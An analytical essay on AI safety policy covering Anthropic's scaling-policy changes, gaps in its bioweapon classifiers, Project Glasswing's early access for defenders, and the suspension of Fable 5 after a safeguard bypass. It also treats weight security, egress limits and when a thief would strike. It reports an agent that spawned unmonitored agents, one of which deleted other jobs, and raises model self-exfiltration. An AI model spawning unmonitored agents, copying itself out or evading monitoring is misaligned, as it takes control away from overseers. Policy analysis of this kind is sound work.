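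A company that can use its judgement to act before a rule requires it to can also change the rule. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that could replace the scarce experts they would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat it has in mind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give such attackers significant help yet do not meet the new threshold. The formal trigger therefore comes later than before, although Anthropic had restricted much of Fable 5's use in biology without waiting for it.

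### The dropped pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment. It separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do, including ASL-3 safeguards, from stronger measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to take alone.

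Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that the danger to society depends on all AI developers. If it paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe an incentive problem as well: a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would force it to pause or adopt very burdensome measures.

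The break-even example shows why the company could keep ASL-3 and still drop the pause. Suppose that holding back a model costs 20 a month in lost income and research, and that a dangerous model would cause 30 a month in harm. A pause is then worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 67 per cent. If half of the harmful users would switch to a rival's unprotected model, the pause prevents at most 15 a month in harm, so it is never worthwhile. Safeguards that cost 1 a month would still be worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeded 6.7 per cent.

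But the example leaves out any effect of the pause on other companies and governments. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted the collective action that the company says is missing. A published report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release would be a weaker signal. They think the change makes such releases more likely and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They add that Anthropic's own logic implies it should press harder for regulation.

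Their overall view still became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and a footnote in the old policy already allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They preferred openness about this to a promise the company would not keep, and they valued the regular risk reports that the new policy requires. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi was less forgiving, writing that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

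That complaint has merit, because a promise to pause affects the plans of employees, customers and rivals only if they believe it, and after a company withdraws one promise, its next will be harder to believe. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. With such a lead, a pause would send few users to a rival. But the promise applies only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, so it does not cover a model whose only dangerous ability is in biology.

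After dropping the commitment, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. According to the same article, OpenAI had also paused work, although this somewhat weakened its competitive position, and it proposed industry-wide standards. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. These standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, but OpenAI did not say who would enforce them.

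### Failures and misuse since 2025

A company may believe that its safeguards are on when they do not cover some users. Anthropic first deployed its ASL-3 classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious exchanges.

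Anthropic then had an AI model search all the messages people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, but that other such gaps probably exist. It has raised its estimate of the risk that its models posed in February 2026 from very low to low.

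This failure counts both for and against early activation. Anthropic found the gap after eleven months of practice, some of it on models less capable than Fable 5. But running the classifiers longer did not by itself reveal the problem, because there was no record of what they would have blocked. A company benefits from practice only if it also checks that the safeguards are working.

Most of the known misuse falls outside what the ASL-3 classifiers cover. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several companies' AI tools, including for work on explosive devices. In biology, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents five cases of scientists whose research could also serve weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

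The classifiers worked as designed in two of the cases. They blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and they confined a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In the other three cases, on poxviruses, venoms and toxins, the work went ahead largely unhindered because the classifiers are designed to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

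The chikungunya case also supports Anthropic's point about competitors. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform that served the researchers sent it to another company's model, and the platform's operator returned within days of being banned. One company's safeguards may therefore prevent less harm than you would infer from its records of blocked requests.

Looking back, Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that Opus 4 was well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. But ASL-3 concerns help for novices, so this does not settle whether Opus 4 needed it. Even if Opus 4 turned out to have been harmless, the decision to apply ASL-3 would not have been a mistake, because Anthropic had to choose before it could know.

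Anthropic no longer rules out that its newest models could meaningfully help experts. It has concluded that classifiers cannot reliably tell a weapons developer from a drug researcher in expert-level work, and that it can safely offer the most powerful biological abilities only to vetted users.

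## Holding back an AI model so that defenders can prepare

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to about 50 vetted organisations that build or maintain important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted them to repair their flaws before attackers had a similar tool. AI policy researchers call this differential access, which means giving defenders a capability earlier than others or in a stronger form. The defenders' head start is the period in which they have the capability and attackers do not.

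According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the programme of that name began with eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. It warned that the defensive work might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company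 was hurrying because it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and they could release them without safeguards against misuse.

Schneier (2026) denies in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers could already run the same search with other models, so holding Mythos back gave defenders only a small head start. But attackers must also exploit the flaws they find, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Mythos's lead was therefore probably larger in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

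### Why repair became the bottleneck

Finding a software flaw protects users only once they install a patch. Before that, someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The software's maintainers then have to design and release the patch. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, but the later steps still depend mostly on people.

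Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for its own search of open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
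| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some had asked Anthropic as early as May to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said then that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck gives a bleaker figure. It counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, only 15 more than in September. But the ledger seems to lag behind the running count. VulnCheck noted in September that the running count showed 421 patches when the ledger showed 202. The running count has since risen by 208, or a little over 100 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws,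 though some of those reports are false alarms or duplicates.

Companies that repair their own code are much faster. Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Volunteers cannot expand their work like that. Security reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic now also offers a scanner that sends findings to maintainers without human review, so the maintainers have to check them. Of 34 such reports that curl has published, its maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

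Others can still find a reported flaw that nobody has repaired, and exploit persistence falls as more people search with similar tools. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen AI find several security flaws that another researcher then found independently. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. In Anthropic's ledger, duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, this jump does not show when the rediscoveries happened.

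Users also have to install a patch before attackers work out the flaw from it. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. Defenders have therefore finished preparing only when the fix is running on their systems.

### The chance that defenders finish first

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a formula for this race. Selected defenders receive a model now, and everyone else receives it after *τ* years. The defenders finish putting their protection in place at a rate of *μ* per year, so they need 1/*μ* years on average. Attackers obtain an adequate substitute, for example by stealing a model or using a competitor's, at a rate of *λ* per year. The formula assumes that the two events are independent and that the chance of each one happening in the next short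 period doesn't depend on how long the wait has already been.

The chance that the defenders finish in a very short interval d*t* at time *t* is *μe*^(−*μt*) d*t*. The chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is *e*^(−*λt*). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives the chance that the defenders finish before both the attackers and the public release:

*P* = ∫₀^*τ* *μe*^(−(*μ*+*λ*)*t*) d*t* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × [1 − *e*^(−(*μ*+*λ*)*τ*)]

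The first factor is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that someone wins before the window closes.

In Commey's example, *μ* is 0.5, *λ* is 4 and the window is one year. The formula gives 0.111 × 0.989, or about 0.11. With a defender rate of 4 and an attacker rate of 1, it gives 0.8 × 0.993, or about 0.79. The window is a year long in both cases. Other combinations give:

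| Average time defenders need | Average time attackers need | Three-month window | One-year window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 8% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 years | 1 year | 10% | 26% | 33% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 months | 1 year | 57% | 79% | 80% |

When defenders and attackers are both fast, defenders do better with a three-month delay before release than they would if both sides were slow and the company never released the model. Once the delay is long compared with the time either side needs, extending it adds almost nothing, because the defenders' chance of success then depends on how fast they deploy relative to how fast attackers find a substitute. Commey therefore recommends tying the public release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a fixed number of months.

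Whether a product is repaired in time can depend mostly on its slowest supplier. Suppose a product contains one company's code, which takes three months on average to repair, and a library maintained by volunteers, which takes two years. Attackers need a year on average, and the window lasts a year. The company has a 79 per cent chance of finishing in time and the volunteers have a 26 per cent chance, so the chance that both finish in time is only 24 per cent. Funding the volunteers would therefore help the product's users far more than speeding up the company's work.

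Constant rates fit Anthropic's forecast poorly. If attackers need nine months on average, the middle of the forecast range, the formula implies a 28 per cent chance that they have a substitute within the first three months, whereas the forecast implies almost no chance. If attackers instead need exactly nine months, defenders who take three months on average finish first with a probability of 95 per cent, compared with 75 per cent under the formula. But repair takes several steps in sequence, so defenders finish very early less often than the formula implies. The two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured the rates well enough to say which is larger.

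### Who is delayed

The main argument for giving defenders earlier access is that a flaw needs repairing only once. An attacker who gets the same model a year later cannot use a flaw that everyone has already fixed. Even a short head start can therefore have a lasting benefit, if the right defenders have access and use it.

But withholding a model delays some groups more than others. A release gives a group something new only if the group has not already found a substitute. If it finds substitutes at a rate of *λ* per year, the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Suppose that well-funded attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and small defenders at a rate of 0.5. After a year, 14 per cent of the attackers and 61 per cent of the defenders would still lack one. Commey proves that under withholding, attackers have the capability for longer than defenders,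 with later time discounted, if and only if attackers find substitutes faster.

This alone does not justify a release. If the model were five times as useful to these attackers as to the defenders, releasing it after a year would still add slightly more to attack than to defence. A public release would also give the full capability to many casual criminals who would never find a substitute. The best reason for holding a model back may therefore be to keep it from casual criminals, rather than from the foreign intelligence services that dominate public discussion.

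Many defenders are also left out. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had admitted only about 200 organisations by June. Adding recipients protects more software but makes a leak more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers find a substitute elsewhere at a rate of 1 a year, and that the risk of leaks adds 0.002 to this rate for each recipient. Defenders need three months on average, and the window is a year. If 50 recipients look after a fifth of all important software, about 16 per cent of that software is protected in time. If 200 recipients look after half of it, about 37 per cent is, so the wider programme is better despite the higher risk of a leak.

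A company can also share a model's benefits without sharing the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a service that does this with a later version of Mythos. Anthropic also added $35 million in credits for open-source security, but these help only where maintainers have time to use them.

Safeguards on AI models may block defenders without special access while they are responding to an attack. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Its staff asked commercial models to analyse records of the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers. Hugging Face still recommended that commercial models keep their safeguards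 and that defenders have a vetted model of their own as a fallback.

Early access can also give some companies a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the first Glasswing partners, sell security products, and their smaller competitors did not have the model at the start. Commey points out that an AI company earns revenue and keeps control over its customers by restricting access, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Its own judgement of how long to withhold a model is therefore a poor guide to what is best for society. A company may also publish a model too early to weaken a competitor, while others suffer the harm from misuse.

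Holding back a model gives defenders a head start that lasts at most until open-weight models catch up, and that lag is shrinking. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. If the newer figure held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic gave a longer estimate of its lead over open-source models, 6 to 18 months, according to eWeek's *Anthropic May Open Mythos Cyber AI to the Public Within Weeks*.

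Competitors with closed models may have caught up sooner. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, wrote in July that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made it untenable for Anthropic to leave its best public model out of its subscriptions. That competition was over general quality rather than skill at hacking.

Not everyone can use open weights as soon as they are published. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, eleven days after announcing the model, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Smaller models are much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers also have other options, such as copying a model's abilities from its outputs.

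Commey also compares the total benefits and harms of four policies: permanent control, a head start followed by publication of the weights, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. In the base case, the head start does slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards, and both do better than permanent control. But across 2,048 sets of assumptions, publication with safeguards is best in 44 per cent, the head start in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and publication with few restrictions in 7 per cent. Permanent control is best in 8 per cent of cases when the assumed ranges are narrow and in 32 per cent when they are wide. The results are too sensitive to invented inputs for a company to use them to choose a policy, but it can use them to identify which quantities it needs to measure.

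### The release and suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, two months after starting Glasswing, Anthropic released two versions of a single underlying model of the same class. The public version, Fable 5, had classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model, while Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, did not have these restrictions. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI had made progress towards one. Such a release can let the public use the model's other abilities while defenders keep their head start in cybersecurity for as long as the safeguards hold.

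Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both versions to all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for every user. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

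The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code.

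Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. It said the same standard would stop essentially all new releases by leading developers. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

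If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers already had substitutes for everything the bypass revealed, so suspending Fable 5 gained defenders no time. But officials had to decide before they had those results, and a narrow bypass might have been the first sign of a broader one. As with early safeguards, officials could reverse a suspension but not the help attackers had already received. This is a reasonable argument for suspending Fable 5 briefly. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the abilities that the bypass was supposed to unlock. Glasswing partners kept some of their tools because the order did not affect the older Mythos Preview.

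Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

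Giving the government access to models before release is a less disruptive way to catch such problems. Anthropic had worked with officials on the approach behind an executive order of 2 June on advanced AI. After the suspension, it promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that the agencies could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also proposed a voluntary standard for all leading developers.

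Early testing would not necessarily have prevented the dispute. The US government and AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the Amazon report still came as a surprise. Officials and companies also lacked an agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Anthropic and several partners have begun drafting one that would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

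The order of 2 June also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, which checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the defenders who need to act. This addresses the repair bottleneck, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone had fixed the flaws.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In November 2026 Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software designed to test an organisation's defences with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks broke into systems or put services out of action.

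These attackers did not need a model like Mythos, although the timing seems to fit the worry about open-weight models, since September came five months after the start of Glasswing. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that the tools tried weak passwords and abused exposed interfaces between programs. The NCSC said that attackers were not exploiting new flaws, or even known flaws that lacked a patch. Two free attack tools, Artex and Cairn, had also come out that year. Glasswing could hardly have prevented such attacks by repairing code, so the rise does not show that its head start failed, though it does show that many organisations needed a different kind of help.

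By contrast, the NCSC's yearly totals fell. It supported victims in 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The year before, it had handled 429, nearly half of them nationally significant, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). On these figures, nationally significant incidents fell by more than half in the year Mythos appeared. But the NCSC may have changed how it counts them, Glasswing existed for less than five months of that year, and the count ended just before the autumn rise.

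We can't tell from these figures what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or to nobody. Without the repairs, the autumn might have brought a second wave of attacks through flaws in code. Publicity about Mythos might also have encouraged criminals to try AI tools sooner, or led attackers to use stored exploits before defenders found the flaws. The NCSC may have noticed more AI-assisted attacks partly because it was looking for them.

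Data on individual flaws are just as ambiguous. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic. Maintainers may have repaired the others in time, or few of them may have been useful to attackers. Most flaws never appear in known attacks anyway. Only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 by mid-November were on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

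Comparing attacks on software that Glasswing partners searched with attacks on similar software that nobody searched would be more informative. Even then, attackers probably target the partners' software more often, because Anthropic chose partners whose software matters most. Commey asks AI companies to record in advance who receives a model, how long those organisations take to put protections in place, and when substitutes become available. Anthropic's running count provides some of this information, but it stops at the release of a patch, so it does not show how many users have installed it.

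## Protecting model weights from theft

Holding back a model gives defenders a head start only as long as nobody steals it. The company cannot enforce safeguards on a stolen copy or take it back, just as with published weights, and it may never learn that the copy exists.

Using a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

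### Five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by their resources and defines a security level to match each one:

| Security level | Attackers it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

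RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from tricking an employee out of a password to a military takeover. With the experts' help, it estimated how feasible each method was for each category of attacker. For example, an amateur has a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has a more than 80 per cent chance, according to a summary by RAND (2024). A defence against a method belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use it.

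These odds are for one operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and repeated attempts raise them. If five independent attempts each have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent.

Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company that has done everything required for level 3 may still have no defence against some of them. The experts agreed much less about states than about ordinary criminals. *Implications of the AI security gap* quotes RAND as reporting that, at the extremes, some experts thought level 3 was enough to stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. Levels 4 and 5 are therefore best guesses at what would work.

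Level 3 is now much better specified. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, lists 262 controls adapted from a NIST catalogue. The controls address the 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders. A company should be able to introduce them step by step within 6 to 12 months.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said neither is fully at level 3 (Free Press Journal, 2026).

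Anthropic's own assessment is similar. Its August 2026 risk report acknowledged that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-day exploits, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company added that no other leading developer meets that standard either. Its admission about itself is better evidence than the anonymous rating, because a company has little reason to understate its own security.

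### Lead time and exposure

A company that will need protection against states has to start building it in advance. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, writes that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models advance in months. In 2024, RAND estimated that a company could carry out most of RAND's urgent recommendations within about a year, but that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take five years.

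A simple model shows what this lead time costs. Let *m* be the average number of months until the company has a model worth a state's effort to steal, with the same chance of its arriving in any month. Let *L* be the number of months from today until the protection works. The chance that the model arrives first is

1 − *e*^(−*L*/*m*)

The company is exposed in every month in which it has such a model but no working protection. After *u* months, the chance that the model has arrived is 1 − *e*^(−*u*/*m*). Adding this up from today until the protection works gives the expected exposure:

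*L* − *m*(1 − *e*^(−*L*/*m*))

If the model is 12 months away on average and protection takes 9 months to build, a company that starts now has a 53 per cent chance of being late and an expected exposure of 2.7 months. If it starts six months later, the chance rises to 71 per cent and the exposure to 6.4 months. Other lead times give:

| Time to build protection | Chance of being late if work starts now | Expected exposure | Chance if work starts in six months | Expected exposure |
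|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 39% | 1.3 months | 63% | 4.4 months |
| 9 months | 53% | 2.7 months | 71% | 6.4 months |
| 12 months | 63% | 4.4 months | 78% | 8.7 months |
| 5 years | 99% | 48 months | 99.6% | 54 months |

Nine months is the middle of RAND's range for level 3, which does not cover attacks by states. If a state wants to steal the model, the last row is more accurate.

The exposure is an average over cases where the company finishes in time and cases where it is very late. With a nine-month lead time, a company that starts now but finishes late is exposed for about five months.

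Delaying the start by a month adds expected exposure of one month times the chance that the defences will be late. With a nine-month lead time that chance is about half, so the first month of delay adds about half a month. The company should start now if a month of exposure costs more than about 1.9 times what a month's delay saves. This calculation stays the same every month until the model arrives, so the company should either start at once or wait until the need arises and accept nine months of exposure. Under these assumptions, putting the decision off for six months is never the best plan.

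The company could also do only the slowest parts early. A data centre's site, construction and hardware are hard to change later, but the company can plan them long before it commits most of the money. If planning takes two of the five years, doing it now would cut the wait from five years to three once the need is clear. Early planning gives the company a real option to build the rest, which is worth the price if the company has a fair chance of needing it.

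### If the need has already arisen

The model assumes that nothing worth a state's effort to steal exists yet. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concluded in early April 2026 that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences.

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in 2025, they did not cover states that target the company specifically, because Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to those states' ability to do harm. It is no longer sure of this for its newest models. Anthropic may also never release its most capable models to the public. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes an internal model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but still has only ASL-3 protection.

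If the need already exists, the exposure lasts for the whole lead time, which is 9 months if work starts now and 15 if it starts in six months. The delay therefore adds six months of exposure instead of 3.8. A company that thinks there is an even chance the need has already arisen should expect 5.8 months of exposure if it starts now and 10.7 if it waits.

These months matter because a theft can't be undone. Suppose an exposed company has a 5 per cent chance each month of losing its weights. The chance of a theft is then 37 per cent over 9 months and 54 per cent over 15 months. Protection that arrives after a theft can't secure the stolen model, but it can still protect the next one.

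Quick, partial measures are also worth more once the need has arisen. Over nine months, a measure that takes two months to introduce and then halves the monthly risk would reduce total exposure to the equivalent of five and a half months at full risk. Anthropic's experience suggests that such measures exist. It began a company-wide effort in April, set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its normal work, and reported that most teams had met them by early summer.

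A company can also delay the model instead of speeding up its protection. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, Anthropic did this when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In the original example, delaying the valuable model by six weeks while security work continues lowers the chance that protection is late from 53 to 46 per cent and the exposure from 2.7 months to 1.9. The delay does not protect a valuable model that the company already has.

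### Making the weights slow to copy

The size of a leading model's weights helps the defender. RAND puts them in the terabytes, so they take far longer to steal than a password or design document. Anthropic's 2025 protections therefore include egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The company hoped to get the limits low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to copy a model before someone noticed.

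How well this works depends on how quickly the company detects the theft. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the chance of detection is the same every day:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Chance of finishing if detection takes 10 days on average | Chance if it takes 198 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 16% | 91% |
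| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | Almost none | 39% |

The last column uses the average discovery time in the public breach reports that Farhang and Grossklags examined. When detection takes that long, even a very strict limit leaves the thief a good chance of succeeding, so the company has to improve monitoring along with the limits.

Monitoring at Anthropic has had gaps. In one incident, an employee whose AI use was not monitored ran an agent on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents, one of which deleted many other jobs. According to rud.is, the company learned of the agents from the deletion, not from its monitoring. A thief who only copied files would not have left such an obvious sign.

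A thief could also compress the weights, carry them out on a drive, or find a second copy on a less protected system. RAND therefore recommends keeping all copies on a few closely watched systems and letting fewer people use them. Anthropic requires two people to approve any access to the weights, so an attacker who takes over one account still has to get past a second person. An employee requesting access needs a physical security key and a stated reason, and the permission expires automatically.

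Since April 2026, Anthropic's computing clusters have blocked all outgoing traffic by default. By 2025, OpenAI had adopted a similar rule to protect its weights, along with isolated systems and fingerprint checks at some doors, according to Babel's Ukrainian account of a Financial Times report. Such rules may also stop a model from copying itself out, a danger Anthropic now lists alongside theft by people.

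But a company that sells access to a model cannot disconnect it from the internet entirely. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. Anthropic has said it may eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and sees its bandwidth limits as preparation for that. Outsiders can't easily judge Anthropic's progress. The August report lists ten controls, but the public version omits the caveats on six of them and does not identify which six.

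### When a thief would strike

A thief with hidden access to a company's systems can copy today's model or wait for a better one. An attacker with a stored exploit faces a similar choice. Here, persistence, *P*, is how likely the thief's access is to last until the next model if the thief doesn't copy today's, and stealth, *S*, is how likely it is to last if the thief does.

Let today's model be worth 1 to the thief until the next one appears, and let the next one be worth *a*. Stealing now brings 1 at once and a chance *S* of also stealing the next model, for a total of 1 + *βSa*. Waiting brings *βPa*. The thief should therefore wait only if

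*β*(*P* − *S*)*a* > 1

With a discount factor of 0.95 between models, the results are:

| Chance that unused access survives | Chance that access survives a theft | Waiting pays only if the next model is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.3 times as much |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.6 times as much |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 10.5 times as much |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3.5 times as much |

A thief who can copy weights unnoticed should take every model as it appears, but one who expects to be noticed has good reason to wait, particularly if the next model will be a large advance. The formula slightly overstates the case for waiting, because it ignores how useful today's model would still be to the thief after a better one exists.

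A stolen model may lose much of its value within months as open-weight models catch up, so a single theft might give a state only a short lead. Lasting access is therefore more valuable than one copy, and an unreleased model is a better target than a released one, since competitors may take longer to match a model they have never seen.

The last row of the table covers a thief that expects to lose its access soon. Like a search for flaws, announcing a rebuild of the company's systems lowers *P* and may prompt a waiting thief to steal at once. The company might still be better off, because it loses today's model instead of a more powerful one. But it would do better to look for intruders before announcing the rebuild.

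Unlike most data thieves, a thief waiting for a later model has not yet copied the weights it wants. The defender could therefore prevent the theft that matters most by resetting passwords, replacing keys and rebuilding servers just before training a much better model.

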